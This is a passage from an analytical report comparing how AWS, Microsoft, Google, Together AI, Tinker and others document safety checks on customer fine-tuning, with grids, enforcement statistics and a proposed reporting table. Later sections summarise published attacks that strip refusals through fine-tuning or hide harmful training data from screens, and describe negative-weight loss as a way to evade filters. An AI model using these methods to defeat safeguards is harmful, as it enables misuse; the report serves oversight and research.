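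Microsoft divides responsibility similarly in an article on Azure AI Foundry, its platform for AI models. Microsoft scans its most prominent models for malware, security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and tampering before release, and puts a notice on those it has scanned. It describes fine-tuned models as "your models that stay in your tenant", meaning the customer's own area of Azure. It also advises customers to test any model as part of their complete system. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI* similarly encourages developers to understand and test their models and to choose filter thresholds that suit their business.

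| Company | What it takes on | What it leaves to the customer | Safety checks on tuned models documented elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | A secure service and platform protections | Training data, access and outputs | Automated tests against Anthropic's terms |
| Microsoft | Isolation between customers and security scans of prominent models | Testing the model in the customer's own system | Two-stage evaluation of tuned OpenAI models |
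| Google | Fixed filters and tools for adjustable filtering | Testing and choice of filter levels | None in the tuning guides |

The last column shows that the way a provider divides responsibility with its customers reveals little about the checks it runs. Microsoft's article doesn't mention its two-stage evaluation, so a buyer who read only that article would underestimate what Microsoft does. AWS's customisation guidance likewise omits the tests that can fail a job over Anthropic's terms. Google uses similar language about customers testing their models, but its tuning guides describe no safety check.

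Part of the reason is that these documents grew out of computer security, where the main worry is an attack on the customer. AWS, for example, discusses outsiders who steal or poison training data, and Microsoft discusses malware inside a model. But harmful fine-tuning may start with the customer. Encrypting the training data doesn't prevent a customer from training a model to write phishing emails, and tight access controls help little when the authorised user is the one misusing the model.

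There is still a good case for giving customers much of the work. Customers know what their models are for. Ayala's organisation, for example, knew why its classifier needed violent examples, while Microsoft's automated check could detect only the violent text. The insurer from the earlier example can test whether its claims model misstates what a policy covers, which no general harm test would detect. Customers may also not want a cloud provider to inspect their confidential data more than necessary.

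But a customer who wants a harmful model has no reason to report a failed test. An honest customer may not know they need to run one, particularly if the training data looks harmless and the tuning guide recommends measuring fluency. Even crude checks by the provider are useful in both cases.

A comparison should therefore record these responsibility statements but not treat them as evidence that a control exists. If a cloud salesperson answers a question about screening by citing shared responsibility, the buyer can follow up with yes-or-no questions about whether the provider checks the training file for harmful content, whether it tests the tuned model, and whether a failure stops deployment.

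### Rows for Google and AWS

AWS needs two rows because the evidence for its tests concerns Anthropic's models much more than Nova.

| Provider and model | Customer vetting | Data screening | Post-training evaluation | Monitoring in use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini | Silence | Silence | Silence | Described control | Reserved right |
| AWS, Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock | Silence | Described control | Described control | Reserved right | Reserved right |
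| AWS, Nova on Bedrock | Silence | Customer duty | Silence | Reserved right | Reserved right |

Google's row is based on its tuning overview and guides, its safety and filter documentation, and its description of abuse monitoring. These sources don't include the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service, whose section 4.3 covers generative AI safety and abuse and could change some of the codes. Google's advice to test models doesn't count as a customer duty in the evaluation cell, for the same reason Larkfield's advice on accuracy didn't.

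The AWS rows use the June 2026 abuse-detection text and the troubleshooting and customisation guides. The evaluation code for Claude is based only on the billing warning. If that warning is no longer on the main site and nothing has replaced it, the code should change to "silence". The data-screening code for Nova is based on a narrow requirement in the June text that customers keep illegal images out of their uploads.

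Google gets a higher code than AWS in the monitoring column, but its monitoring may not be better. Google states that it uses classifiers across its generative AI services but doesn't say whether this includes tuned models. AWS mentions tuned models specifically but says only that its classifiers "may" cover them. Both cells need a note because AWS gets the lower code even though its statement is more specific.

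## What hosts of open-weight models document

Together AI and Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind Tinker, both publish long lists of things customers may not do and reserve the right to check for violations. But neither company's terms describe screening training data for harmful content or a safety test that a tuned model must pass.

The rules in usage policies are at least binding. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) contrasts them with model cards, which list uses a model isn't meant for but have no legal force.

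### Together AI's terms

Together AI forbids customers to use its services to communicate material that is libellous, obscene, pornographic or harmful to minors, that infringes intellectual property, or that encourages conduct that could be a crime. A training file of instructions for fraud would presumably break these rules. However, they don't mention removing a model's refusals, so a customer who did that with innocuous examples might not break any of them. The base model's licence may be stricter, and it takes priority if it conflicts with Together's terms. Customers who choose different models can therefore be under different rules on the same service.

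Together also forbids customers to send it financial or medical information "of any nature", or sensitive personal data such as birth dates. The insurer from the earlier example would almost certainly break this rule by uploading its old claims letters. Software could easily spot card numbers or birth dates in a file, but Together doesn't mention such a check in its terms. The insurer could train its model on the letters and not learn that it had broken the rule until a dispute arose, so it would do better to negotiate an addendum before uploading them.

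Together says it "may monitor" customers' use to assess compliance and the quality of its service. Its definition of the service includes fine-tuning, so this right could extend to training jobs, but the clause doesn't mention training files or explain what the monitoring involves. Together may also look for abuse in technical data such as logs and usage statistics. That data excludes customers' content. It might reveal a suspicious pattern, but Together promises not to use it in a way that identifies customers, so it couldn't use the data to work out whose account to suspend.

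Together reserves the right to suspend or terminate access if it determines that a customer has breached the terms, if it needs to prevent a credible risk of harm, or if the law requires it. Together doesn't explain in the terms how it would discover a breach.

Together AI's terms of service are dated 19 May 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a change on that day. Its tracker page, *Together AI Terms of Service*, lists two important changes up to October 2026. One concerns how long payments take to clear and the other adds a link to a model licence, so neither affects safety checks. Together's page still showed the May date in November, after the October edit, so buyers should save a copy of the terms rather than rely on the date.

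### Two sets of rules for Tinker

Exhibit A of Tinker's January 2026 terms contains 21 prohibitions. Most protect the service, for example from scraping, spam and overloaded servers. A few concern harmful content, including fraud, the promotion of hatred or violence, and anything Thinking Machines Lab considers harmful or objectionable "in our sole discretion". Customers may not upload legally protected health or financial information, which could also be a problem for the insurer. Like Together's terms, Exhibit A doesn't mention removing refusals.

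Thinking Machines Lab added a more specific policy on 15 July 2026, when it released Inkling, its first AI model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that anyone can download Inkling's weights from Hugging Face and that customers can fine-tune the model on Tinker. The new policy lists harms such as mass-casualty weapons, malicious code, phishing and instructions for making illegal drugs. It overrides Tinker's terms where the two conflict, but it covers only the company's own models. A customer who fine-tunes a Qwen model on Tinker must follow Exhibit A and Qwen's licence.

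The July policy addresses harmful fine-tuning by forbidding customers to remove safeguards to do something else the policy prohibits. The wording is awkward and could also be read as a ban on any removal of safeguards, but the narrower reading fits the company's conduct, since it has trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and funds outside research on adversarial fine-tuning.

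On that reading, whether a customer breaches the rule depends on their purpose. A dataset may show that someone is removing refusals but not why, since a safety researcher and a fraudster could upload the same file. To enforce the rule before any harm occurs, the company would need to know something about its customers as well as their data.

Tinker's launch gave the impression that Thinking Machines would vet users. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*, Tinker began as a private beta, and developers had to request access. BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product* described a waitlist from which the company would approve users over time, and added that "this vetting" could help prevent abuse. That was BGR's interpretation, and a company may also use a waitlist because it has too few machines.

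The waitlist ended when Tinker became generally available, which SiliconANGLE (2025) dates to 12 December 2025. In its announcement, Thinking Machines Lab wrote that "Everybody can use Tinker now" and didn't mention any vetting in place of the waitlist. The January terms require customers to give accurate account information and confirm that they are not under sanctions. Neither requirement involves asking what the customer wants to train.

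The terms also let Thinking Machines Lab review anything customers upload or generate, by automated or manual means, remove any of it, and suspend access immediately for a breach. Customers whose contracts end for other reasons get 30 days to export their data and any downloadable weights, but the company does not promise this to customers it terminates for a breach. Someone who had trained a harmful model and not yet downloaded it could therefore lose it.

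### Safety tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines publishes a substantial account of safety testing for Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small, but it doesn't cover the models customers make from them. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes internal tests of dangerous knowledge, of requests for harmful content, and of harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking knowledge, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

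A worst-case test is the part most relevant to fine-tuning. The company tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then repeated its tests on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The tuned versions provided no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

This is useful evidence about the most a customer could do with Inkling in those fields, although the company ran the experiment itself and a determined attacker might tune the model better. It doesn't cover the Qwen and Kimi models on Tinker, or fraud, harassment and sexual material, where a model needs little expert knowledge to do harm. An honest customer also can't learn from it whether a particular tuned model still refuses what it should. The company accepts that refusals are not "a durable safeguard" in an open-weight model, which is a reason to test each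 tuned model.

In the same essay, Thinking Machines presents hosted fine-tuning as a stage between selling access to a model and releasing its weights. It argues that hosted fine-tuning is safer than a full release because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access. This is a good description of what a host can do, but Thinking Machines doesn't explain in the essay what Tinker monitors or which guardrails it has. The argument also depends on the provider keeping the weights, and Tinker customers can download theirs.

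### What zero data retention prevents

Under zero data retention, a host doesn't keep a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing a request. Together offers this as a setting. *Secure Training*, from the host Fireworks AI, describes it as the company's default for models in use.

A host that doesn't retain content can still check requests as they arrive. Together AI's *Zero data retention* explains that content may pass through memory and temporary caches while the company serves a request. An automated classifier could read the content there and block a harmful answer. But the host can't review the content later, so it would have trouble noticing a customer who splits a harmful task into many ordinary-looking requests, and it would have little evidence to show a customer who disputed a suspension.

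ConductAtlas quotes a stronger statement from Together's privacy policy, that the company "cannot later access" content processed under this setting. The quotation needs checking against the policy, because ConductAtlas has withdrawn some of the clauses it published from Together's terms.

Together says it still retains files uploaded for fine-tuning when a customer turns on zero retention. The setting therefore doesn't stop Together from screening those files, and it wouldn't stop the company from running its own test prompts on the finished model. If a salesperson says zero retention makes such checks impossible, the buyer should ask which data they mean.

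Two copies of Together AI's *Privacy and security* differ on data retention, so it is unclear whether new customers' prompts are stored by default. One copy lists zero retention as enabled for new organisations, while the other lists prompt storage as on by default. An administrator can check the account settings.

A host can promise most customers short retention and still keep the evidence it needs to act on abuse. Under its terms for batch inference (running many requests through a model as one job), DigitalOcean doesn't keep prompts for any purpose beyond that job, but it keeps policy-violating content for up to a year as evidence for law enforcement. This implies that DigitalOcean has some way of identifying violations, though its retention table doesn't explain how. The arrangement isn't specific to fine-tuning.

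### Customer-written training loops and downloads

Because Tinker customers choose the loss function, they can use harmless-looking data to teach harmful behaviour. In ordinary supervised tuning, the loss for an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ to a prompt x is

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gives to each token and every weight wᵢ is 1. Training reduces L, which makes the answer more likely. If the weights are −1, reducing L makes the same answer less likely. A file of polite refusals would pass almost any content filter, but training on it with negative weights would push the model away from refusing.

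Screening is still possible because, according to the Thinking Machines documentation, customers send the loss function to the host along with the data. A useful screen would have to interpret the two together. It would also have to read images, which Tinker accepts for some models.

Tinker customers can send prompts to a model while it is still training, through the same kind of interface that many applications already use. A customer could therefore get harmful answers from an intermediate version before the finished model is tested. The host could test each version before allowing prompts, but that would slow down the experimentation customers come for. It could instead allow a limited number of prompts during training and require a test before heavier use or a download.

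The table summarises how each arrangement affects the five control points.

| Control point | Zero data retention | Customer-written training loop | Weight download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | Little effect | More useful, because the data alone reveals less | More useful, because the host can't withdraw the model later |
| Data screening | Little effect if the host keeps training files, as Together does | Must cover each batch and the loss function | Must happen before the download |
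| Post-training evaluation | Little effect, because the host can write its own test prompts | Needs a trigger, and customers may use the model before the test | Must happen before the download |
| Monitoring in use | Live checks only | Must also cover prompts sent during training | Stops for the downloaded copy |
| Enforcement | Less evidence for investigations and appeals | The host can stop a run partway through | Can close the account but not recover the model |

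### Why hosts might publish so little

One possible reason is that the base weights are already public. A customer whose job fails a check can download the same model and tune it elsewhere, so the check may prevent very little. Thinking Machines makes a related argument for releasing Inkling, which it judged by how much risk the model would add beyond existing open-weight models. It doesn't use this argument to explain why Tinker's documents describe no checks on customers' jobs.

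The argument is stronger for small models than for large ones. SiliconANGLE reports that Tinker can train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, its weights would need thirteen processors with 80 GB of memory each, and training would need more. Few people have that hardware, so a host that tunes such a model gives most customers something they couldn't easily get by downloading it. The argument also leaves out customers who weaken a model's refusals by accident and would want to know.

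Privacy is another possible reason, and hosts advertise it. Fireworks AI promises never to use customers' training data for its own or shared models, and Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar promise. But these promises cover how a host uses data, and neither company cites privacy as a reason not to screen it. Microsoft screens the data and keeps only the verdict, which shows that screening can be compatible with privacy. Some customers may still object to any inspection, so a host that wants their business has a reason not to draw attention to its checks.

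Small hosts may also have too few staff to review rejected jobs and answer complaints. Complaints about Microsoft's and OpenAI's checks make this plausible, but the hosts don't give this reason in their documents. It also can't be the whole explanation, because Google and Amazon have far more staff and publish little about checks on Gemini and Nova tuning.

Thinking Machines comes closest to giving a technical reason. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August 2026, offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for work on problems that include detecting hazardous training data. It explains that the effect of a single document is hard to predict, that good labels often require scarce experts, and that paraphrasing may defeat a classifier. It also asks whether ordinary fine-tuning could accidentally make a model misbehave well beyond the task it was trained on. A content filter might not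 flag the data in such a case, which is a reason to test the tuned model too.

These difficulties are real and consistent with the modest detection rate in Egler's experiments. But OpenAI and Microsoft face them too, and both still describe checks.

### The grid for all providers

The grid below adds Together AI and Tinker to the earlier rows.

| Provider and model | Customer vetting | Data screening | Post-training evaluation | Monitoring in use | Enforcement |
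|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Silence | Described control | Described control | Silence | Silence |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models | Described control | Described control | Described control | Described control | Customer duty |
| Google, Gemini | Silence | Silence | Silence | Described control | Reserved right |
| AWS, Claude 3 Haiku | Silence | Described control | Described control | Reserved right | Reserved right |
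| AWS, Nova | Silence | Customer duty | Silence | Reserved right | Reserved right |
| Together AI | Customer duty | Customer duty | Silence | Reserved right | Reserved right |
| Thinking Machines Lab, Tinker | Customer duty | Reserved right | Customer duty | Reserved right | Reserved right |

Together's row draws on its terms, its guides to preference tuning and LoRA, and its pages on privacy and retention. The vetting code reflects little more than a minimum age of 13 and a duty to provide accurate billing information. The data-screening code is a close call because "may monitor" could be read generously as a right to inspect training files. But that clause doesn't mention them, whereas Thinking Machines Lab explicitly includes customers' datasets. Together also sells an evaluation tool, but advertises it as a way to measure quality, so the evaluation cell remains "silence".

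Tinker's row draws on its terms, the July policy, its documentation and the company's posts about safety. The row's code for evaluation is based on a clause in which customers promise not to develop a model that breaks the law or violates other people's rights. The clause makes customers responsible for the finished model but doesn't require them to test it.

The comparison table has no rows for Fireworks AI, DigitalOcean or Hugging Face. Fireworks' privacy promises and DigitalOcean's retention table cover too little to support five codes for either company. Coding any of the three as silent would first require searching its terms, usage policy and tuning guides.

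The grid shows no described controls for either open-weight host, though they may still run checks. Amazon's Nova row also has none, and Google's has only one, for monitoring, so the grid doesn't divide neatly between open-weight hosts and companies that sell closed models. The described controls correspond more closely to who made the model being tuned. All six for data screening and post-training evaluation concern models made by OpenAI or Anthropic, including those that Microsoft and AWS host.

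One explanation is that some developers require checks when another company tunes their models. AWS's tests fit this explanation because they apply Anthropic's terms. A developer that has already released its weights has less control over how anyone tunes them, and so less reason to require a host to run checks. Seven rows are too few to confirm this, but Microsoft's documentation is a good test because Microsoft tunes both OpenAI's models and open-weight models such as Llama on the same platform. If it documents the same two checks for Llama, the explanation is probably wrong.

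OpenAI will soon stop accepting jobs. Microsoft could then be the only provider in the grid with both checks documented for new jobs, unless AWS still tunes Claude 3 Haiku. A customer who moves from OpenAI to Together or Tinker would have no public commitment that the new host will screen the training data or test the tuned model.

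## What enforcement figures reveal about fine-tuning misuse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all publish enforcement figures, but their headline figures cover reports, accounts and product reviews, not fine-tuning jobs, training files or tuned models. Figures on fine-tuning would help show what a provider has stopped, because a provider can describe a check in detail and still catch very little with it.

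### OpenAI's threat reports and child-safety figures

OpenAI's threat reports are mostly case studies. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that OpenAI banned for running covert influence campaigns. It doesn't give the number of accounts in either group. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) covers a Cambodian operation that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a running total of over 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but the number of accounts in a network can vary widely.

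OpenAI's June 2026 report doesn't mention fine-tuning, but that is only weak evidence that fine-tuning misuse is rare. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and both groups in the report used ChatGPT, where users can't tune a model. OpenAI also can't see some misuse. It notes in the same report that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that operators run themselves.

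The child-safety figures are true totals. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that passes them to police, for January to June 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 in the same months of 2025. Abuse may not have risen by the same proportion, because OpenAI may report the same user or image more than once and also counts follow-up reports. The total presumably includes reports of illegal images in training files, but the figures don't separate these from reports of images uploaded to ChatGPT.

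### Anthropic's banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million Anthropic gave for the previous six months. It doesn't explain the increase.

The grounds for a ban have also changed. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, whereas both 2026 editions add the terms of service and the rules on which countries may use Claude. A ban for logging in from an unsupported country therefore counts the same as a ban for using Claude to write malware. The new wording may affect comparisons with 2025, but it can't explain the jump between the two 2026 editions.

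Anthropic also publishes figures on appeals, which makes its data more useful than a count of bans alone. It received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the number appealed. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 36,000 appeals and 1,500 overturned bans for late 2024, or about 4%. Neither percentage is an error rate for all bans, because there were only three or four appeals for every 100 bans, and people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

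Anthropic's child-safety figures also usefully separate reports by how Anthropic found the material. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from matching files against known illegal images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation, such as grooming. These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. A similar breakdown for fine-tuning would show whether data screening or testing the finished model was catching more.

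Fine-tuning doesn't appear in these figures. If AWS blocks a Claude tuning job under Anthropic's terms, the block may not lead to a ban on an Anthropic account, so it could easily go uncounted. Anthropic's separate report under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) wouldn't fill this gap, because it covers certain features of Claude.ai, its chat service.

### Microsoft's reviews and outside counts of Hugging Face

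Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) mainly counts Microsoft's reviews of its own work. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use cases were custom solutions for customers. These cases are the closest the counts come to covering fine-tuning, but they are projects that Microsoft's own teams submitted for review, not jobs that customers ran on Azure.

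Microsoft also reports that its Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025 and escalated over 600 of them to full AI safety or security cases. These submissions are reports of possible flaws in Microsoft's products, so there is no reason for them to include cases where a customer's training file fails the data check.

Four searches found no moderation report from Hugging Face, but there is an outside count of some models it hosts. In 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users had moved more than 5,000 image models there after another site, Civitai, banned them. People typically make such models by fine-tuning a general image model on photographs of one person, so this is one of the few public counts of harmful fine-tuned models. It also shows a limit of any single host's figures, since Civitai could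 have reported thousands of removals while the same models remained available on Hugging Face.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) audited Spaces, which are applications that run on Hugging Face, and found evidence of output moderation in just 3% of them. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Margaret Hassan then asked Hugging Face how many tools it had identified as capable of making nonconsensual intimate images, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. Both figures are needed because the number removed means little without the number identified. Transformer had earlier sent Hugging Face a list of models for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, and the company removed some but not all of them.

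| Publisher | What the figures count | Fine-tuning counted separately? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, threat reports | Networks and selected groups of accounts | No count in the June 2026 report |
| OpenAI, transparency page | Child-safety reports, pieces of content and government requests | No |
| Anthropic | Banned accounts, appeals, reversals and child-safety reports | No |
| Microsoft | Release reviews and submissions about possible flaws | Not in its figures on release reviews or incident response |
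| Hugging Face | No moderation report found | No count found |

The table leaves out Together AI, Fireworks AI and AWS because we did not search for their enforcement reports. They may publish figures, so a buyer should ask them.

### Why the number of blocked jobs isn't enough

OpenAI gave one clue to the number of fine-tuning jobs in *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), which reported that thousands of organisations had trained "hundreds of thousands of models" since August 2023. If that means at least 200,000, customers were producing more than 800 tuned models a day. The figure is old and covers only finished models, so it leaves out any job that OpenAI blocked before training. It still suggests that even a rare kind of misuse could involve a fair number of jobs.

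Suppose a provider receives 200,000 jobs, of which 200 are malicious. Its screen catches 90% of the malicious jobs and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

0.90 × 200 + 0.01 × 199,800 = 180 + 1,998 = 2,178

A second provider receives the same mix of jobs, but its screen catches only 30% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 1.06% of the rest:

0.30 × 200 + 0.0106 × 199,800 ≈ 60 + 2,118 = 2,178

Both providers could truthfully report blocking 2,178 jobs, but the first let 20 malicious jobs through and the second let 140 through. Most of the blocked jobs were harmless in both cases, because harmless jobs outnumber malicious ones by almost a thousand to one.

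In general, if N is the number of jobs, m the number that are malicious, c the share of malicious jobs caught and w the share of other jobs wrongly blocked, then

blocked jobs = c × m + w × (N − m)

Even if a provider publishes N, the total number of jobs, readers still can't work out how many jobs were malicious, what share of those were caught, or what share of legitimate jobs were wrongly blocked. The same total of 2,178 blocked jobs would also fit 1,000 malicious jobs, a catch rate of 90% and a wrongful-block rate of about 0.64%.

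Appeal counts do little to distinguish the two providers. If a tenth of the wrongly blocked customers appealed and won, the first provider would report about 200 reversals and the second about 212. Careful review of a random sample of blocked jobs would show the difference more clearly. In a sample of 300, reviewers should find about 25 malicious jobs at the first provider and eight at the second.

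That still doesn't show how many malicious jobs got through. Reviewing a sample of the jobs that passed would be nearly useless, since 1,000 of them would contain on average 0.1 malicious jobs at the first provider and 0.7 at the second. Each provider could instead submit harmful files of its own and count how many its screen stops. Out of 100 such files, the first provider's screen should stop about 90 and the second's about 30. The result applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, so a provider that tested only openly violent text would learn little about how well its screen catches subtler files.

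### A minimal reporting table

A useful report has to give the number of jobs submitted and the number blocked at each control point, along with reasons, appeals and reversals. The table below shows one way to do this, using invented figures for six months at an imaginary provider. The second row uses the total from the calculation above.

| Control point | Total checked | Blocked | Most common reason | Appeals | Reversals |
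|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer vetting | 6,000 applications | 90 | Identity not confirmed (61) | 20 | 8 |
| Data screening | 200,000 jobs | 2,178 | Violence (830) | 400 | 310 |
| Post-training evaluation | 195,000 tuned models | 585 | Illicit advice (240) | 110 | 35 |
| Monitoring in use | 50,000 models in service | 70 flagged | Fraud (32) | None at this stage | None at this stage |
| Enforcement | 70 flagged models | 41 withdrawn | Fraud (25) | 12 | 3 |

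A full version would list every reason and account for the 2,822 jobs that passed data screening but never reached the safety evaluation because customers cancelled them or a technical error stopped them. Jobs that fail because the evaluation itself breaks down also need a separate line.

Three notes would make the table much easier to interpret. The provider should split the figures by tuning method, because supervised and reinforcement jobs need different checks. It should say how many customers submitted the blocked jobs, since one person who resubmits the same file ten times produces ten blocked jobs. It should also publish the results of its sample review and planted tests, even if each is a single percentage.

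Social media companies' experience supports linking the columns like this. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* criticised X because X's report did not meaningfully link the number of reports of illegal hate speech it received to the number of items it removed. Reversals also matter, since platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that people contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by Agence Europe. Contested decisions are probably more likely to be wrong than average, but a count of removals alone would not have shown any of those mistakes.

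A shared format would also let buyers compare providers. The European Commission introduced standard machine-readable templates for platforms after finding that their reports varied widely in format and categories. Platforms published the first harmonised reports in February 2026. Hugging Face (2024) had suggested a script to turn the data files into easily readable documents, and a similar script would suit fine-tuning reports.

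OpenAI's job logs and Microsoft's stored verdicts already contain some of the necessary records, though Microsoft would need to add each harm category to a running tally before discarding the rest. Once OpenAI stops taking fine-tuning jobs, it could publish totals for the service's entire life.

### Customer privacy and small numbers

A count of blocked fine-tuning jobs reveals none of the confidential training data that providers may object to disclosing, and a provider can keep the count without keeping the files. The main privacy risk comes from narrow categories. If only one hospital group in a small country uses reinforcement tuning, a table that combines country, industry and tuning method could reveal that its job was blocked.

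The provider can deal with this by leaving out country and industry and merging the smallest categories. Hiding a single number isn't always enough. If a provider reports 12 blocked jobs, nine for violence and two for sexual content, anyone can work out that the hidden category contains one job. Merging the hidden category with sexual content as "other, three" avoids that.

The second objection is that people will misread small numbers, and they might well. A rise from three blocked models to six looks large but could easily be chance. If blocks occur independently at a steady rate, a count of three is consistent with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8, and a count of six with an average of about 2.2 to 13. A count of zero may mean that nobody misused the service or that the screen doesn't work.

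These are good reasons to explain the uncertainty in the totals, but not to withhold them. Other companies already release small counts. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reported categories with as few as two notices in the first half of 2025, along with notes on what it had counted. OpenAI itself lists 28 emergency requests from governments.

A provider may still worry that reporting 2,178 blocked jobs will make it look more dangerous than a competitor that reports none. The concern is fair for whoever publishes first, but buyers can reduce it by asking every provider for the same table before signing a contract.

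## Using published attacks as evidence about providers

Since 2023, researchers have submitted harmful or disguised data to commercial fine-tuning services and published what happened. Each study records whether a provider stopped particular data for a particular model at a particular time, so it can be read as an audit even though it wasn't planned as one.

### The first attacks on OpenAI

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on small sets of openly harmful questions and answers. OpenAI's existing screening of training data flagged none of them. The researchers then gave the model 330 prohibited requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Training on ten examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers rated 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on 100 examples raised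 it to 91.8%.

A stricter screen was possible at the time. GPT-4 gave all 100 training examples the worst rating, whereas OpenAI's public moderation API flagged only 21 of the answers. The team told OpenAI about the results before publishing them, and wrote that OpenAI might add protections in response.

A month later, *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) reported a similar result for GPT-4. After training on 340 examples, the model gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. The team estimated that repeating the work would cost under $245, mostly for writing and sorting the examples. The team worked with OpenAI, which responded by filtering some harmful prompts, but the training data still passed OpenAI's checks when the paper was written.

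OpenAI soon began blocking Zhan's dataset, as Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues found in *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (December 2023). When they submitted their own openly harmful datasets, OpenAI rejected them for GPT-4 but accepted them for GPT-3.5. A buyer who knew only that "OpenAI screens training data" could therefore have wrongly assumed that it rejected such datasets for both models.

Qi et al. and Pelrine et al. also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's refusals. Pelrine et al. trained GPT-4 on 100 harmless examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 71.2%, although the test prompts were worded to encourage such answers. It would be unfair to count this result against data screening, because the training file contained nothing to reject and only a test of the fine-tuned model could have caught the problem.

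### Attacks on stronger checks

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Halawi, Wei and colleagues attacked GPT-4 as part of OpenAI's red-teaming programme, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses. OpenAI's screen flagged 99% of an openly harmful dataset, and OpenAI rejected the job. The researchers then disguised the harmful material, and OpenAI accepted it. The tuned model refused every harmful request in plain English but complied with 99.4% of disguised ones, compared with 0.6% for the original GPT-4. A post-training evaluation that used only plain requests would have passed this model.

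This attack needed far more data than the earlier ones. At the price Zhan and colleagues estimated for GPT-4 training, it would have cost about $5,300, so the 20-cent figure from 2023 isn't typical of attacks on a screened service.

The researchers gave OpenAI more than 90 days' notice. When they published, OpenAI was offering GPT-4 fine-tuning only to trusted commercial partners, but the paper doesn't present that restriction as a response to the attack.

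In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues provide good evidence that OpenAI's post-training evaluation can work. They tuned four OpenAI models on datasets of 5,000 examples that included some harmful ones. OpenAI disabled the tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini models. The tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 models, which according to the paper had no such evaluation, remained available and gave moderately harmful answers. OpenAI's guides don't mention this difference between models.

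The researchers then altered the data, and a fine-tuned GPT-4o passed. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 94% to 4%. One author thought of the attack in a morning and carried it out in an afternoon.

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, argue that checks that judge one training example or one conversation at a time, as many do, are limited in principle. These checks have to allow some examples that contain harmful text because legitimate customers need them, as Ayala's organisation did for its classifier. If someone spreads a harmful lesson across examples that are each acceptable, these checks can't stop it without also rejecting legitimate work.

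The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, built such a dataset, and OpenAI accepted it for fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The fine-tuned GPT-4o correctly answered 98.4% of prohibited multiple-choice questions about explosives. The researchers don't consider this the most practical attack, and their argument doesn't apply to checks that look for patterns across a whole dataset.

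They also retested the two methods from Halawi and colleagues with new questions. OpenAI's screen accepted one of the resulting datasets. In the other, it flagged questions about weapons but accepted questions about copyright. At least part of the weakness therefore remained months after OpenAI had learned of it.

### The one study of several providers

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI models, Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku on AWS Bedrock. Their main experiments used 100 harmful examples, and the cost of each job on a closed model averaged about $50. They scored answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The strongest attacks scored 0.8 or more. For GPT-4.1, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of the researchers' work.

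According to the paper, OpenAI and Bedrock moderated training data and Vertex AI didn't. Google's tuning guides may therefore have omitted any mention of screening because Vertex AI didn't do any, at least in 2025. Google's screening cell in the disclosure grid stays "silence" but needs a note about this finding.

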